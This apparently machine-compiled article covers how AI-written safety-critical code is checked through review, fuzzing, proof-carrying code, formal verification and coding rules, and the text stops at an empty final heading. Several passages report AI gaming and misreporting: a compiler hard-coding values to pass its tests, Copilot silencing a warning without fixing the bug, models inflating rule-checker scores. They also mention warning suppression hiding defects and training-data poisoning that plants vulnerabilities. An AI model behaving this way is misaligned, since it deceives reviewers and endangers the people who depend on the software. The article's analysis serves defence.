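# Using AI reviewers, formal verification and automated theorem proving to secure safety-critical software

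## Safety-critical software and the ways of checking it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or do great damage to property or the environment, such as the programs that time a pacemaker's pulses or apply a car's brakes. Whether code is safety-critical depends on how it is used. The same routine for unpacking compressed data is harmless in a game but safety-critical in a radiotherapy machine. Traditionally, engineers wrote safety-critical programs by hand, and other engineers read and tested them before release. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can write code on request much faster than people can read it, making it harder for engineers to review all of it before release. Researchers and companies have turned to two methods: having models review code as well as write it, and proving mathematically that a program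 has some property, with a machine checking the proof.

The generating model is the language model that writes the code being checked. A reviewer model is a language model that reads code and reports defects or approves it. The generating model may also act as a reviewer.

### Safety and security

In engineering, safety is freedom from harm caused by faults, such as a worn sensor, noise on a cable or a programming mistake, while security is freedom from harm that an adversary causes on purpose. They require different reasoning about probability. For example, an engineer can protect a message against noise by adding a checksum, which is a number computed from the message's contents. If some of the bits change by accident, the checksum will almost certainly stop matching. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the altered message will always pass the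 check.

A connected controller needs protection against both faults and forged messages. An infusion pump that receives its settings over a hospital network, if protected only against faults, is open to anyone on the network who can forge a message. Blocking forged messages is not enough either, because the hospital's own server can send a genuine, encrypted message with the decimal point of the dose in the wrong place. The two aims can also conflict. A pump that stops whenever a message looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but an intruder can easily cut off the drug by sending suspicious messages. The brake controller of a car with a mobile data link has much the same problems.

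### A message handler with a missing check

A single bug can damage both safety and security. The C function below answers a message by sending its contents back, a common way for two machines to confirm that their connection still works. It receives a record of `rec_len` bytes: one byte for the message type, two bytes for the stated length `n` of the payload, and then the payload.

```c
/* rec: one type byte, two length bytes, then the payload */
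size_t handle(const uint8_t *rec, size_t rec_len, uint8_t *reply)
{
    size_t n = ((size_t)rec[1] << 8) | rec[2];  /* length stated by the sender */
    reply[0] = rec[0];
    reply[1] = rec[1];
    reply[2] = rec[2];
    memcpy(reply + 3, rec + 3, n);              /* copy n payload bytes */
    return n + 3;                               /* size of the reply */
}
```

The sender chooses `n`, and the function never checks it against `rec_len`. An 8-byte record, for example, has a 3-byte header and a 5-byte payload, so `n` should be 5. But the two length bytes can hold any number up to 65,535. If they hold that maximum, `memcpy` copies the 5 payload bytes and then the 65,530 bytes of memory after the record. (This assumes that `reply` has room for 65,538 bytes, so that only the read is at fault.) On a server, those extra bytes may include passwords or encryption keys, which the function sends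 to whoever made the request. On a small controller, the read may run past the end of the installed memory, and the processor then halts or restarts, perhaps during an infusion.

Heartbleed followed this pattern. The flaw, which became public in 2014, was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura, the creator of the proof system Lean, writes that the bug survived two years of code review, exposed the private communications of millions of users and cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars to fix.

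The missing comparison is hard to notice but easy to add. The function has to reject any record shorter than three bytes, because its header is incomplete, and then any record for which `n + 3` exceeds `rec_len`.

### What each method examines

An execution is one run of a program on one input. Methods of checking code differ in how many executions they consider and in whether they produce a sample, an opinion or a proof. A sample is a record of what happened on the inputs that somebody tried. An opinion is a reader's judgement, which may be very good and may be wrong. A proof is an argument that holds for every input it covers.

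A specification states, in a formal language, what a program must or must not do. An analyser or prover is sound if every property it declares to hold does hold.

| Method | What it is | Executions examined | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Running the program on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one | One per test | Sample |
| Fuzzing | Testing a program with very many machine-generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail | Some, often millions | Sample |
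| Static analysis | Examining the program's text with a tool, without running it | All of them, approximately, if the tool is sound; otherwise some | Proof of a narrow property if the tool is sound; otherwise closer to an opinion |
| Code review | A person or a reviewer model reads the code and reports defects or approves it | Those that the reader considers | Opinion |
| Formal verification | Proving mathematically that a program meets a specification | All that the specification covers | Proof |
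| Automated theorem prover | A program that searches for a proof without human help | All that the statement to be proved covers | Proof, when the search succeeds |
| Proof assistant | A system in which a person or a model writes a proof that the machine then checks | All that the statement to be proved covers | Proof |
| Proof checker | The small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, whoever wrote it; also called the kernel | None directly: it examines the proof, which covers all | Acceptance or rejection of a proof |

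The handler shows how much these differences matter. A programmer who tests it will probably send a well-formed record, say a type byte, the length 5 and the word "hello", and get "hello" back. Every test like this will pass. Testing every input is impractical even for this toy example, because there are 2⁶⁴ different 8-byte records, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years.

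A fuzzer does better because its random inputs are often malformed, while programmers' test inputs seldom are. For an 8-byte record, only six values of the length field, 0 to 5, are harmless, and the remaining 65,530 all cause a read past the end. A random record will therefore almost certainly trigger the bug. But reading a few bytes too many usually causes no crash, and the function returns normally with some data from adjacent memory in the reply. The fuzzer detects a failure only if the engineers have built the program with extra checks on each memory access and have put the record in a buffer of exactly its own size. Bugs with rare triggers are even harder to find. If the handler misbehaved only when four payload bytes held one particular pattern, blind random trials would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to hit it.

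Testing only a sample of inputs has a further weakness when a model writes the code, because the model can fit the code to the sample. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can compile a working Linux, but by de Moura's account it contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy the test suite. He concedes that more general tests would probably expose this trick. He also makes the broader claim that a sufficiently adversarial producer can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, which seems right for any set that leaves some inputs untried.

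Static analysis needs no inputs. An ordinary C compiler does a little of it. With its warnings turned up, GCC reports that `handle` never uses the parameter `rec_len`, which is the cause of the bug. But if the programmer had logged `rec_len` anywhere in the function, the warning would vanish and the bug would remain. A sound analyser works out which values `n` can take, finds that they run up to 65,535, and raises an alarm at the copy. Such an analyser can also raise false alarms. If another part of the program rejects bad records before they reach `handle`, an analyser that cannot follow that connection will raise the same alarm about safe code.

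Formal verification starts from a specification, for example that `handle`, for every record and every value of `rec_len`, reads no byte outside the record. This cannot be proved for the function as it stands, because it is false. Once the missing comparisons are added, a proof exists, and that one proof covers records of every length, including all 2⁶⁴ records of 8 bytes. For code, the most common automated theorem prover is the SMT solver, which may find such a proof unaided or may run out of time. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a model supplies the argument. The proof checker goes through every step mechanically, so the result does not depend on how clever or honest the person or model is. De Moura wants a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely.

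He is an advocate, and his comparison of testing with proof needs scrutiny. He imagines a model that rewrites an encryption library. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on the bits of the secret key, so an eavesdropper who timed the program precisely could work out the key. He writes that a proof of constant running time would catch this at once, but that is true only if somebody has included constant running time in the specification. A rule such as "read nothing outside the record" is easy to specify, but for many programs it isn't clear what the specification should include. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that one cannot always specify what it means for code to be correct.

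### How much code models write, and who can read it

Nobody has measured what share of the world's new code comes from models. The best-known figures are companies' statements about their own code. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share of more than 80 per cent at Anthropic for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged into the production codebase that the company could attribute to Claude.

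Anthropic has since published a higher figure, stating in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This does not necessarily mean that the share rose ten points in four months. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that the filing leaves "contribution" undefined, and that Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google and Anthropic also both sell coding models, so high figures help them advertise. Companies' figures are hard to compare because some count new code, while others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*).

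Estimates from outside the companies are lower and older. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on GitHub, a site for sharing code (described in Fortune, 2026). In a survey by the firm Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025 (cited in EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

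None of this is specifically about safety-critical software, where there are signs that the use of AI lags. The best hints come from GitHub's yearly statistics, *Octoverse* (2026), which @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* summarised. GitHub detected AI involvement in roughly 40 to 44 per cent of the changes that developers merged in Python, TypeScript and Rust. The range was 21 to 34 per cent for a group of older languages that includes C++, a usual choice for controllers. In a sample of healthcare projects with public code, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) opened fewer than 3 per cent of the proposed changes. Makers of medical devices rarely publish their code, so this is weak evidence about pumps. Investors are still funding AI for this kind of software, and de Moura mentions that Code Metal raised $125 million to rewrite defence-industry code with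 AI.

The growth in volume is better documented. According to @IT's summary, agents started 17 per cent of the pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent, or 110 million, in September. (A pull request is a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the project.) Kumari reported in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that developers merged nearly four times as many pull requests in September as a year earlier.

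Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the stock-market filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter. The company warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but a reviewer still has to read them, and people read no faster than before. If each engineer spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading a colleague's changes, reading eight times as much code with the same care would take four hours, and 45 times as much would take twenty-two and a half. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

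People respond by reading less closely. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that he accepted every change a model proposed and no longer looked at what had changed, although Karpathy wrote his own serious project by hand. An engineer's approval, like those included in Google's figure, can therefore mean anything from a careful reading to a click. Skimming may be reasonable for a web page, but in `handle` the entire defect is a missing comparison, which a reader who skims ten plausible lines is unlikely to notice. Anthropic already has a model review each proposed change before it merges. A more demanding approach is to require whoever produces the code to supply evidence that it is safe.

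## Making the producer of code show that it is safe

The case for demanding evidence from the producer is an argument with three premises:

1. Language models produce code faster than people can review it.
2. The producer can supply evidence of safety more cheaply than the recipient can find faults.
3. The recipient can check this evidence without trusting the producer.

Anyone who accepts all three has good reason to refuse code that comes without such evidence, at least where a failure could kill someone. The producer may be a model, or the programmer or company that runs the model. The recipient is whoever merges or runs the code, and often belongs to the same company.

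The argument does not specify what counts as evidence that code is safe. The evidence could be a review by the model that generated the code, a review by a second model, or a machine-checked proof that the producer supplies. The argument's premises are more plausible for some of these than for others.

### How far review has fallen behind

The most detailed measurements come from a software company with several hundred engineers, whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from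 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The code did not get visibly worse. Engineers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results would count against the whole argument if reversals were a good measure of safety, but He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. Bugs can also take much longer than two weeks to surface; Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. The company sells customer-support software, so the study doesn't show how a pump manufacturer would fare.

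Surveys also suggest that review workload has grown. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of respondents reported having more pull requests to review.

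It is less clear that people neglect AI-written code in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations. Humans there typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it.

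### Which evidence the recipient can check

If the model that wrote `handle` rereads the function and reports no defects, the recipient can rely on that report only by trusting the model's judgment of its own code, which is what is in doubt. Running the review again produces another opinion from the same source. Self-review should still spare human reviewers some obvious faults, and Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through a round of AI review before they submit a change.

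A second model is better in one respect, because the recipient can choose it and keep the producer from controlling it. De Moura insists on this kind of separation for verification tools, since a vendor that sells both the generating model and the check on it has a conflict of interest. But the recipient then has to trust the reviewer model. How much trust it deserves depends on its recall, the share of real defects it reports, and on whether it misses the same defects as the generating model.

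The recipient of code can often confirm a reviewer model's claim that the code is dangerous by reproducing the defect. If the model reports that an 8-byte record with both length bytes at their maximum makes `handle` read past the end, the recipient can run the function on that record with memory checks switched on and see whether it does. An approval gives the recipient nothing to run, so they have to take the model's claim that the code is safe on trust.

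If the producer supplies a proof that the code is safe, the recipient can also confirm this by running a proof checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. It estimates that a checker is a few hundred lines long, and people need to understand only those lines, not the program or the proof.

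It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. For this reason, Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls language models and proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven". Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, turned from formal verification to fuzzing around 2014 because verification would not scale. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

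The producer may even be hostile. De Moura worries about attackers who poison a model's training data so that the model plants subtle vulnerabilities. If the recipient demands a proof that `handle` reads nothing outside the record, a correct checker will reject any code that over-reads, but the code may still have flaws that the proved property doesn't cover.

The difficulty with requiring producers to show that their code is safe is that no evidence has so far been both inexpensive and checkable. An AI model can review code for very little money, but the recipient has to trust the review. A formal proof can be checked without trusting its author, but producing one has traditionally cost far more than writing the code.

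### Proof-carrying code

The idea of making an untrusted producer attach a proof is thirty years old. Operating systems sometimes let an application install a small program inside the system itself, where a bad memory access could corrupt everything. The usual protections, such as interpreting the program or adding checks while it ran, made it slower. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code instead. It works in four steps:

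1. The recipient, whom they call the code consumer, publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that the program makes only permitted memory accesses. It also contains the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees whenever it calls the program.
2. The producer computes the safety predicate for its program, proves it and attaches the proof to the machine code.
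3. The consumer computes the predicate again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that predicate.
4. If the proof passes, the consumer runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee illustrate the policy with a table inside the operating system. Each entry has two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A user's program receives the address `a` of its own entry. It may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Slightly simplified, the precondition is:

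```
rd(a)  and  rd(a + 8)  and  (if tag ≠ 0 then wr(a + 8))
```

Here `rd(x)` means that the program may read address `x`, and `wr(x)` that it may write there. An example program reads both words, adds one to the data, and stores the result only if the tag is not zero. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, adding an `rd` condition for every read, a `wr` condition for every write and an "if" for every branch. For this program, the resulting predicate is the same formula as the precondition, so the proof is trivial. If the programmer forgets to test the tag, the predicate contains an unconditional `wr(a + 8)`, which the precondition does not imply, so no proof exists.

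Tampering doesn't help an attacker either. Someone who deletes the test from the finished program changes the predicate that the consumer computes, so the old proof no longer matches. If an altered program still passes the consumer's check, it also obeys the policy.

`handle` would fail in the same way as the program without its test. A suitable policy would permit reads only within the record's `rec_len` bytes, so the predicate would include the condition that `n + 3` is at most `rec_len`. The function lacks the comparison needed to establish that condition.

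Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application needs. They wrote the filters in hand-optimised assembly language and generated all the proofs automatically. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The following year, Necula reported in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters written for a popular interpreter.

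These filters contained no loops, however. To prove anything about a loop, the producer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Necula found simple rules for producing invariants in his own small example, but he described the general problem as very difficult and as the main obstacle to certifying programs. He doubted that this way of proving safety would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could generate proofs as they translated code. Checking a proof was already fast and simple in 1996, but producing one with reasonable effort was still an unsolved problem.

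### The proposal for language models

Several researchers now think that language models can solve that problem. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer such code to handwritten code. He writes that a model that invents nonsense does no harm, because the proof checker rejects the bad proof and the model has to try again. In December 2025 a human expert still had to guide the work, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. Developers could then stop looking at generated code, much as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

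The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing. A programmer can ignore the machine code because the source code already determines what the program does. A specification such as "read nothing outside the record" determines almost nothing else about the program's behavior, so it lets a programmer ignore only the memory accesses in `handle`.

De Moura wrote in February 2026 that coding by hand was slow and forced people to design carefully. He wants to replace this lost friction with mathematical friction: "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work." He proposes that several teams independently write the proof checker in different languages as a cross-check, and that the whole platform be open source and not controlled by any single vendor. He adds that the goal would be met even if something better replaced Lean, his own system.

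The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues is much broader and mostly concerns AI systems acting in the world. Above some level of risk, they would require developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as developers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already must. Two of their examples concern ordinary software. In one, a model translates a program from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and supplies a proof that the two versions are equivalent and that the new one lacks specified kinds of vulnerability. In the other, a model rewrites old infrastructure software and proves that the new version is free of bugs.

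`handle` complicates the translation example. If the Rust version had to be strictly equivalent, it would have to leak memory too, so someone has to decide on which inputs the two programs must agree. Rewriting old software raises a similar problem, because a model would use the old code to infer what the program is meant to do and might mistake a bug for intended behavior. Under the proposal, the model works out the specification with the software's stakeholders, which should catch some of these mistakes.

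### Objections

Even with perfect provers, someone has to write the safety policy and approve it. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes a project to verify the code of the messaging service Signal, in which people write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. Kleppmann accepts that the hard part moves to the specification, but says writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one.

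A general policy can also serve many programs, as Necula and Lee's did for all their packet filters. This works well for prohibiting bad memory accesses, but much less well for requiring that a particular pump deliver the prescribed dose, because somebody has to write that requirement for that pump. A useless program can also easily satisfy a general policy. For example, a version of `handle` that ignores every message reads nothing outside the record.

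In proof-carrying code, the consumer writes the safety policy that the code must be proved to meet. If the model that generates the code and the proof also writes the specification, the checker can confirm only that the code meets that specification, and the consumer must trust the model to have chosen the right properties to prove. The consumer therefore must at least approve the specification, and must understand it well enough to judge whether those properties are the right ones.

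Another worry is that nobody can hold a model accountable. According to Newman and colleagues, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project both require human review of every pull request, partly so that a person is responsible, while the company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to its agents. Accountability is already weakening in ordinary teams. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49 per cent of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said less often.

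A proof does not settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Necula counted it as a strength that proofs do not depend on personal authority. He argued that a cryptographic signature shows who made a program, but even trusted people make mistakes. He was right about safety, but the company that ships the pump must still answer for any harm, whichever model wrote the code, because it approved the policy and chose to rely on the proof. A written policy makes this responsibility easier to enforce. De Moura notes that a medical device's specification encodes values as well as logic, and that outsiders can audit those values if the specification is public. Whether a pump should stop when a message looks suspicious is one such value judgment.

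Cost seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Producers will skip evidence of safety if it costs more than the code. Kleppmann says that for most systems bugs have been cheaper than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a similar problem with shared open-source code. Every user of OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers, and cheaper proofs would only partly change that. Verified code may also go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified alternative to OpenSSL for encrypting web traffic, but few people adopted it, and applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it.

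Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work has to be done only once, and that checking each new system should take little effort after people have developed good specifications and tools. But software keeps changing. Donaldson quotes a 1979 critique by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. AI models that can redo a proof after every change would largely answer this objection. Donaldson thinks this may now be possible and has started a project, Keystone, to find out how well this works on large software.

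Even if proofs were easier to produce, the recipient would still have to insist on them. In proof-carrying code, the operating system does not run a program whose proof fails, so the producer cannot skip the proof. A company that both produces and receives the code can waive the requirement when it is in a hurry. The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar with human review. As the backlog grew, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead.

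## Coding rules and certification standards

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices cannot simply waive a check when they are busy, because regulators or independent assessors examine their evidence. That evidence has long included a demonstration that the code follows coding rules, which restrict how programmers may write it.

Coding rules matter most for C, which is used to program many small controllers. The C standard leaves the effect of many mistakes undefined, so a program that reads past the end of an array may crash, return stray data or appear to work. The rules forbid constructs that lead to these mistakes or hide them from people and tools.

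The best-known set of coding rules is MISRA C, which began in the motor industry in 1998 and has spread to aerospace and medical devices. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) describes the newest edition, MISRA C:2025, as a modest revision with four new guidelines. (LDRA sells checking tools, and one of its specialists chairs the MISRA C working group.) One new rule forbids a program from reading a member of a union (a piece of memory that can hold values of several types) before setting it, because the program would otherwise treat leftover bytes as a value. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* counts 223 rules in the new edition.

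CERT C, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a similar set of rules that focuses on security. The two sets overlap, and MISRA argues in a published comparison that MISRA C suits security as well as it suits safety. The argument applies mainly to programs that run without an operating system, as many pump controllers do, and less to servers.

Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, complained that most rule sets ran to well over a hundred rules and had little effect on how people wrote code, above all because tools could not check them thoroughly. Holzmann led the software reliability group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft. He proposed ten strict rules instead, including these five:

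- No `goto` statements and no recursion, in which a function calls itself. Recursion can exhaust the memory set aside for functions in progress. Without it, a tool can work out the most that the program will ever need.
- A fixed upper limit on the passes of every loop. This prevents a program from hanging, for instance while it follows a damaged list that leads back to its own start.
- No requests for new memory after start-up. The program then can't run out of memory halfway through a mission or use a block that it has already given back.
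- A check on every parameter that a function receives and every value that another function returns to it. This stops bad data and unnoticed errors from spreading.
- No compiler or analyser warnings, with every warning switched on. If a warning is wrong, the programmer rewrites the code that confused the tool. Holzmann had seen many developers dismiss a warning as false and learn much later that it was right.

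JPL later wrote its own C standard for flight software, which cites both the ten rules and MISRA C.

SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, has the more ambitious aim of supporting proof. It restricts the features of Ada that defeat proof tools, such as having two names for one piece of memory, so that a change made through one name also changes the value read through the other. Programmers add contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. An Ada array carries its bounds, whereas a C pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to. If `handle` were written in SPARK, the tool would report the copy unless it could prove that every index lay inside the record.

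### Decidable and undecidable rules

MISRA C labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. The ban on `goto` is decidable because a tool only has to look for the word in the program's text. The rule that a pointer must stay within its array is undecidable, since whether a program follows it depends on the values the program computes when it runs. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* lists 51 undecidable rules in the 2012 edition. Polyspace Bug Finder covers 44 of them but finds only some of the possible violations of those rules.

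Engineering cannot close this gap completely. Rice's theorem (1953) states roughly that if a question about program behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for every program. Strictly, the theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but the argument behind it also applies to whether a program reads outside an array.

Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program reads past the end of an array. If a program P uses no arrays, and we add a final line that reads past the end of one, the new program makes a bad read exactly when P finishes. The tool could therefore be used to determine whether any such P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. A real controller has finite memory, so a tool could in principle examine every state the controller can reach, but a single kilobyte of memory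 has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

A tool for an undecidable rule must therefore miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer. Bug-finding tools usually miss some violations in order to raise fewer false alarms. Sound analysers miss none but can raise false alarms, and theorem provers may run out of time before reaching an answer.

Holzmann's rule avoids the problem for loops by counting a loop as a violation whenever the checking tool can't prove a limit on its iterations, even if the loop would always stop. This works because a tool can always determine whether it has found a proof. The drawback is that programmers must rewrite harmless loops until the tool can prove their limits. SPARK makes much the same trade-off for a larger set of properties.

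### Both kinds of rule applied to the handler

`handle` does well on the decidable rules. It has no `goto`, recursion or loop of its own, doesn't allocate memory dynamically, and fits easily on a page. A checker might flag it for ignoring `memcpy`'s return value. This is harmless, and the programmer can satisfy the rule by writing `(void)` before the call.

The warning about the unused `rec_len` points to the real bug, but a programmer can just as easily silence it by adding `(void)rec_len;`. AI models can do the same. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to repair a program that calculated a checksum but never used it. Copilot added `(void)xorChecksum;`, which satisfied the rule, but the program still did nothing with the checksum.

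The undecidable rule about pointers does forbid the bad copy. The repair adds two comparisons:

```c
if (rec_len < 3) { return 0; }          /* header incomplete */
size_t n = ((size_t)rec[1] << 8) | rec[2];
if (n + 3 > rec_len) { return 0; }      /* stated length too large */
```

Coding rules differ on whether a function may return early. Holzmann allows early returns when they simplify error handling, but MISRA C++:2008, the rule set Umer used, requires a function to have a single exit at its end.

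After the repair, every read falls within the first `rec_len` bytes. The analyser still has to establish that the record is that long, which depends on all the code that calls `handle`. If the program makes some of those calls through function pointers (variables that hold a function's address), the analyser may not be able to find them all. Holzmann bans function pointers partly for this reason.

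Many simpler tools do none of this and only look for patterns in the text. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) examined why Semgrep, one of these tools, had raised alarms on vulnerable C and C++ programs. Several of the rules it inspected only test whether a program calls a particular risky function, and none of the generic ones relates a pointer to a length or to the size of the memory it points to. In one program, the repair added a call that such a rule reports. A rule that reports every `memcpy` would treat `handle` the same before and after its repair.

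### What a reviewer model can add

A reviewer model adds little for decidable rules, because a conventional checker, such as a search for the word `goto`, takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. *Checkstyle+* (2025), which combined a model with a conventional checker for Java, reported 92 per cent agreement between the model's runs on violations of nine explicit guidelines, and 55 per cent when the model's optional warnings were included.

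Models are more useful where a rule depends on what somebody intended. A tool can confirm that `handle` compares `rec_len` with something, but judging whether the comparison is right requires some understanding of the message format. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested whether models could tell if the code of 109 open-source projects followed the projects' written design decisions. The best models were over 90 per cent accurate overall. They did well when a decision was explicit and directly visible in the code, but struggled with unstated intentions and with decisions that involved several modules.

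AI reviewers are also well suited to reviewing deviations. A MISRA project may break some rules if it records why doing so is safe. For example, an engineer might leave the comparisons out of `handle` and write that the calling code has already rejected malformed records. No pattern matcher can assess that explanation, but a model can read the calling code and look for the check, although its approval would not prove that the deviation is safe.

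Models can also sort the false alarms that analysers raise for undecidable rules. *CodeCureAgent*, an AI agent described in a 2025 paper of that name, handled 1,000 analyser warnings from 106 Java projects by either repairing the code or suppressing the warning. For 96.8 per cent of the warnings, it produced a change that built successfully, removed the warning, raised no new one and passed every test. The rate of correct fixes was 86.3 per cent, which suggests that around one change in ten passed these checks but was still wrong. An agent that can suppress warnings can also hide a real defect, so a person would have to review each suppression in safety-critical code.

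A model that acts on an analyser's findings too readily can also break working code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave three models an analyser's findings to act on. Some findings flagged behaviour that the task required, so the right response was to leave the code alone. An engineer would do that and record a deviation from the rule. For one rule that produced such findings, the guidance led the models to break between 16 and 26 per cent of the programs, depending on the model.

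### How well models write to the rules

Umer asked the free versions of five chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums and complies fully with MISRA C++. PC-lint Plus, a commercial checker, found between 13 and 67 violations in programs of 52 to 69 lines. DeepSeek's program had the fewest, but it did not compile.

Many of these violations were minor. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of test data. Across all five programs, nearly half of the 155 violations were either implicit conversions that changed whether a number could be negative or missing `const` labels, which mark values that must not change. The chatbots' repairs are perhaps more informative. When Umer named the conversion rule and asked them to fix every violation of it, they fixed 17 of 44. ChatGPT fixed all 8 of its own and DeepSeek none of its 5. The study covered only one task and one program per chatbot,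 and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

A larger experiment suggests that better instructions help. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition, and checked the compilable programs against all of MISRA C++:2023. Its method included condensing the long rule texts. The 83 per cent is a relative reduction, so a program that would have had 50 violations would still have eight or nine.

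Violation counts can also make the models look better than they are. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared generated code with code that engineers at AUMOVIO, a car-parts maker, had written before they had an AI assistant. The test covered 822 functions, 574 of them in C, and used pattern matchers to check rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, another automotive standard. On the coding rules for C, the engineers averaged 2.45 violations per function and the best model averaged 1.22.

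The model's code was not necessarily safer. The generated functions checked every pointer and every bound on the spot, which is what the pattern matchers look for. The engineers often left out a check because a caller had already made it, which a pattern matcher can't detect. On a small controller, repeating every check also adds branches that take up memory and make it harder to predict how long the code will run. In C++, where the rules dealt more with the company's own conventions, the engineers had fewer violations, at 0.84 per function against 1.25 for the best model.

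Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks on real projects. One said that its code always conformed to the rules, and five said that it did most of the time. Zinovyeva and colleagues conclude that a model can raise its score on such a checker without producing safer code. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to train or select models by their violation counts.

Following the rules also does not show that a program works correctly. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* tested ten models on writing three automotive modules, with 800 attempts at each module. An industrial analyser and human evaluators found that the programs often met the requirements on how the code should be written. Formal verification showed that 540 attempts at one module were functionally correct, but only 59 and 46 at the other two.

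### Insecure code that obeys every rule

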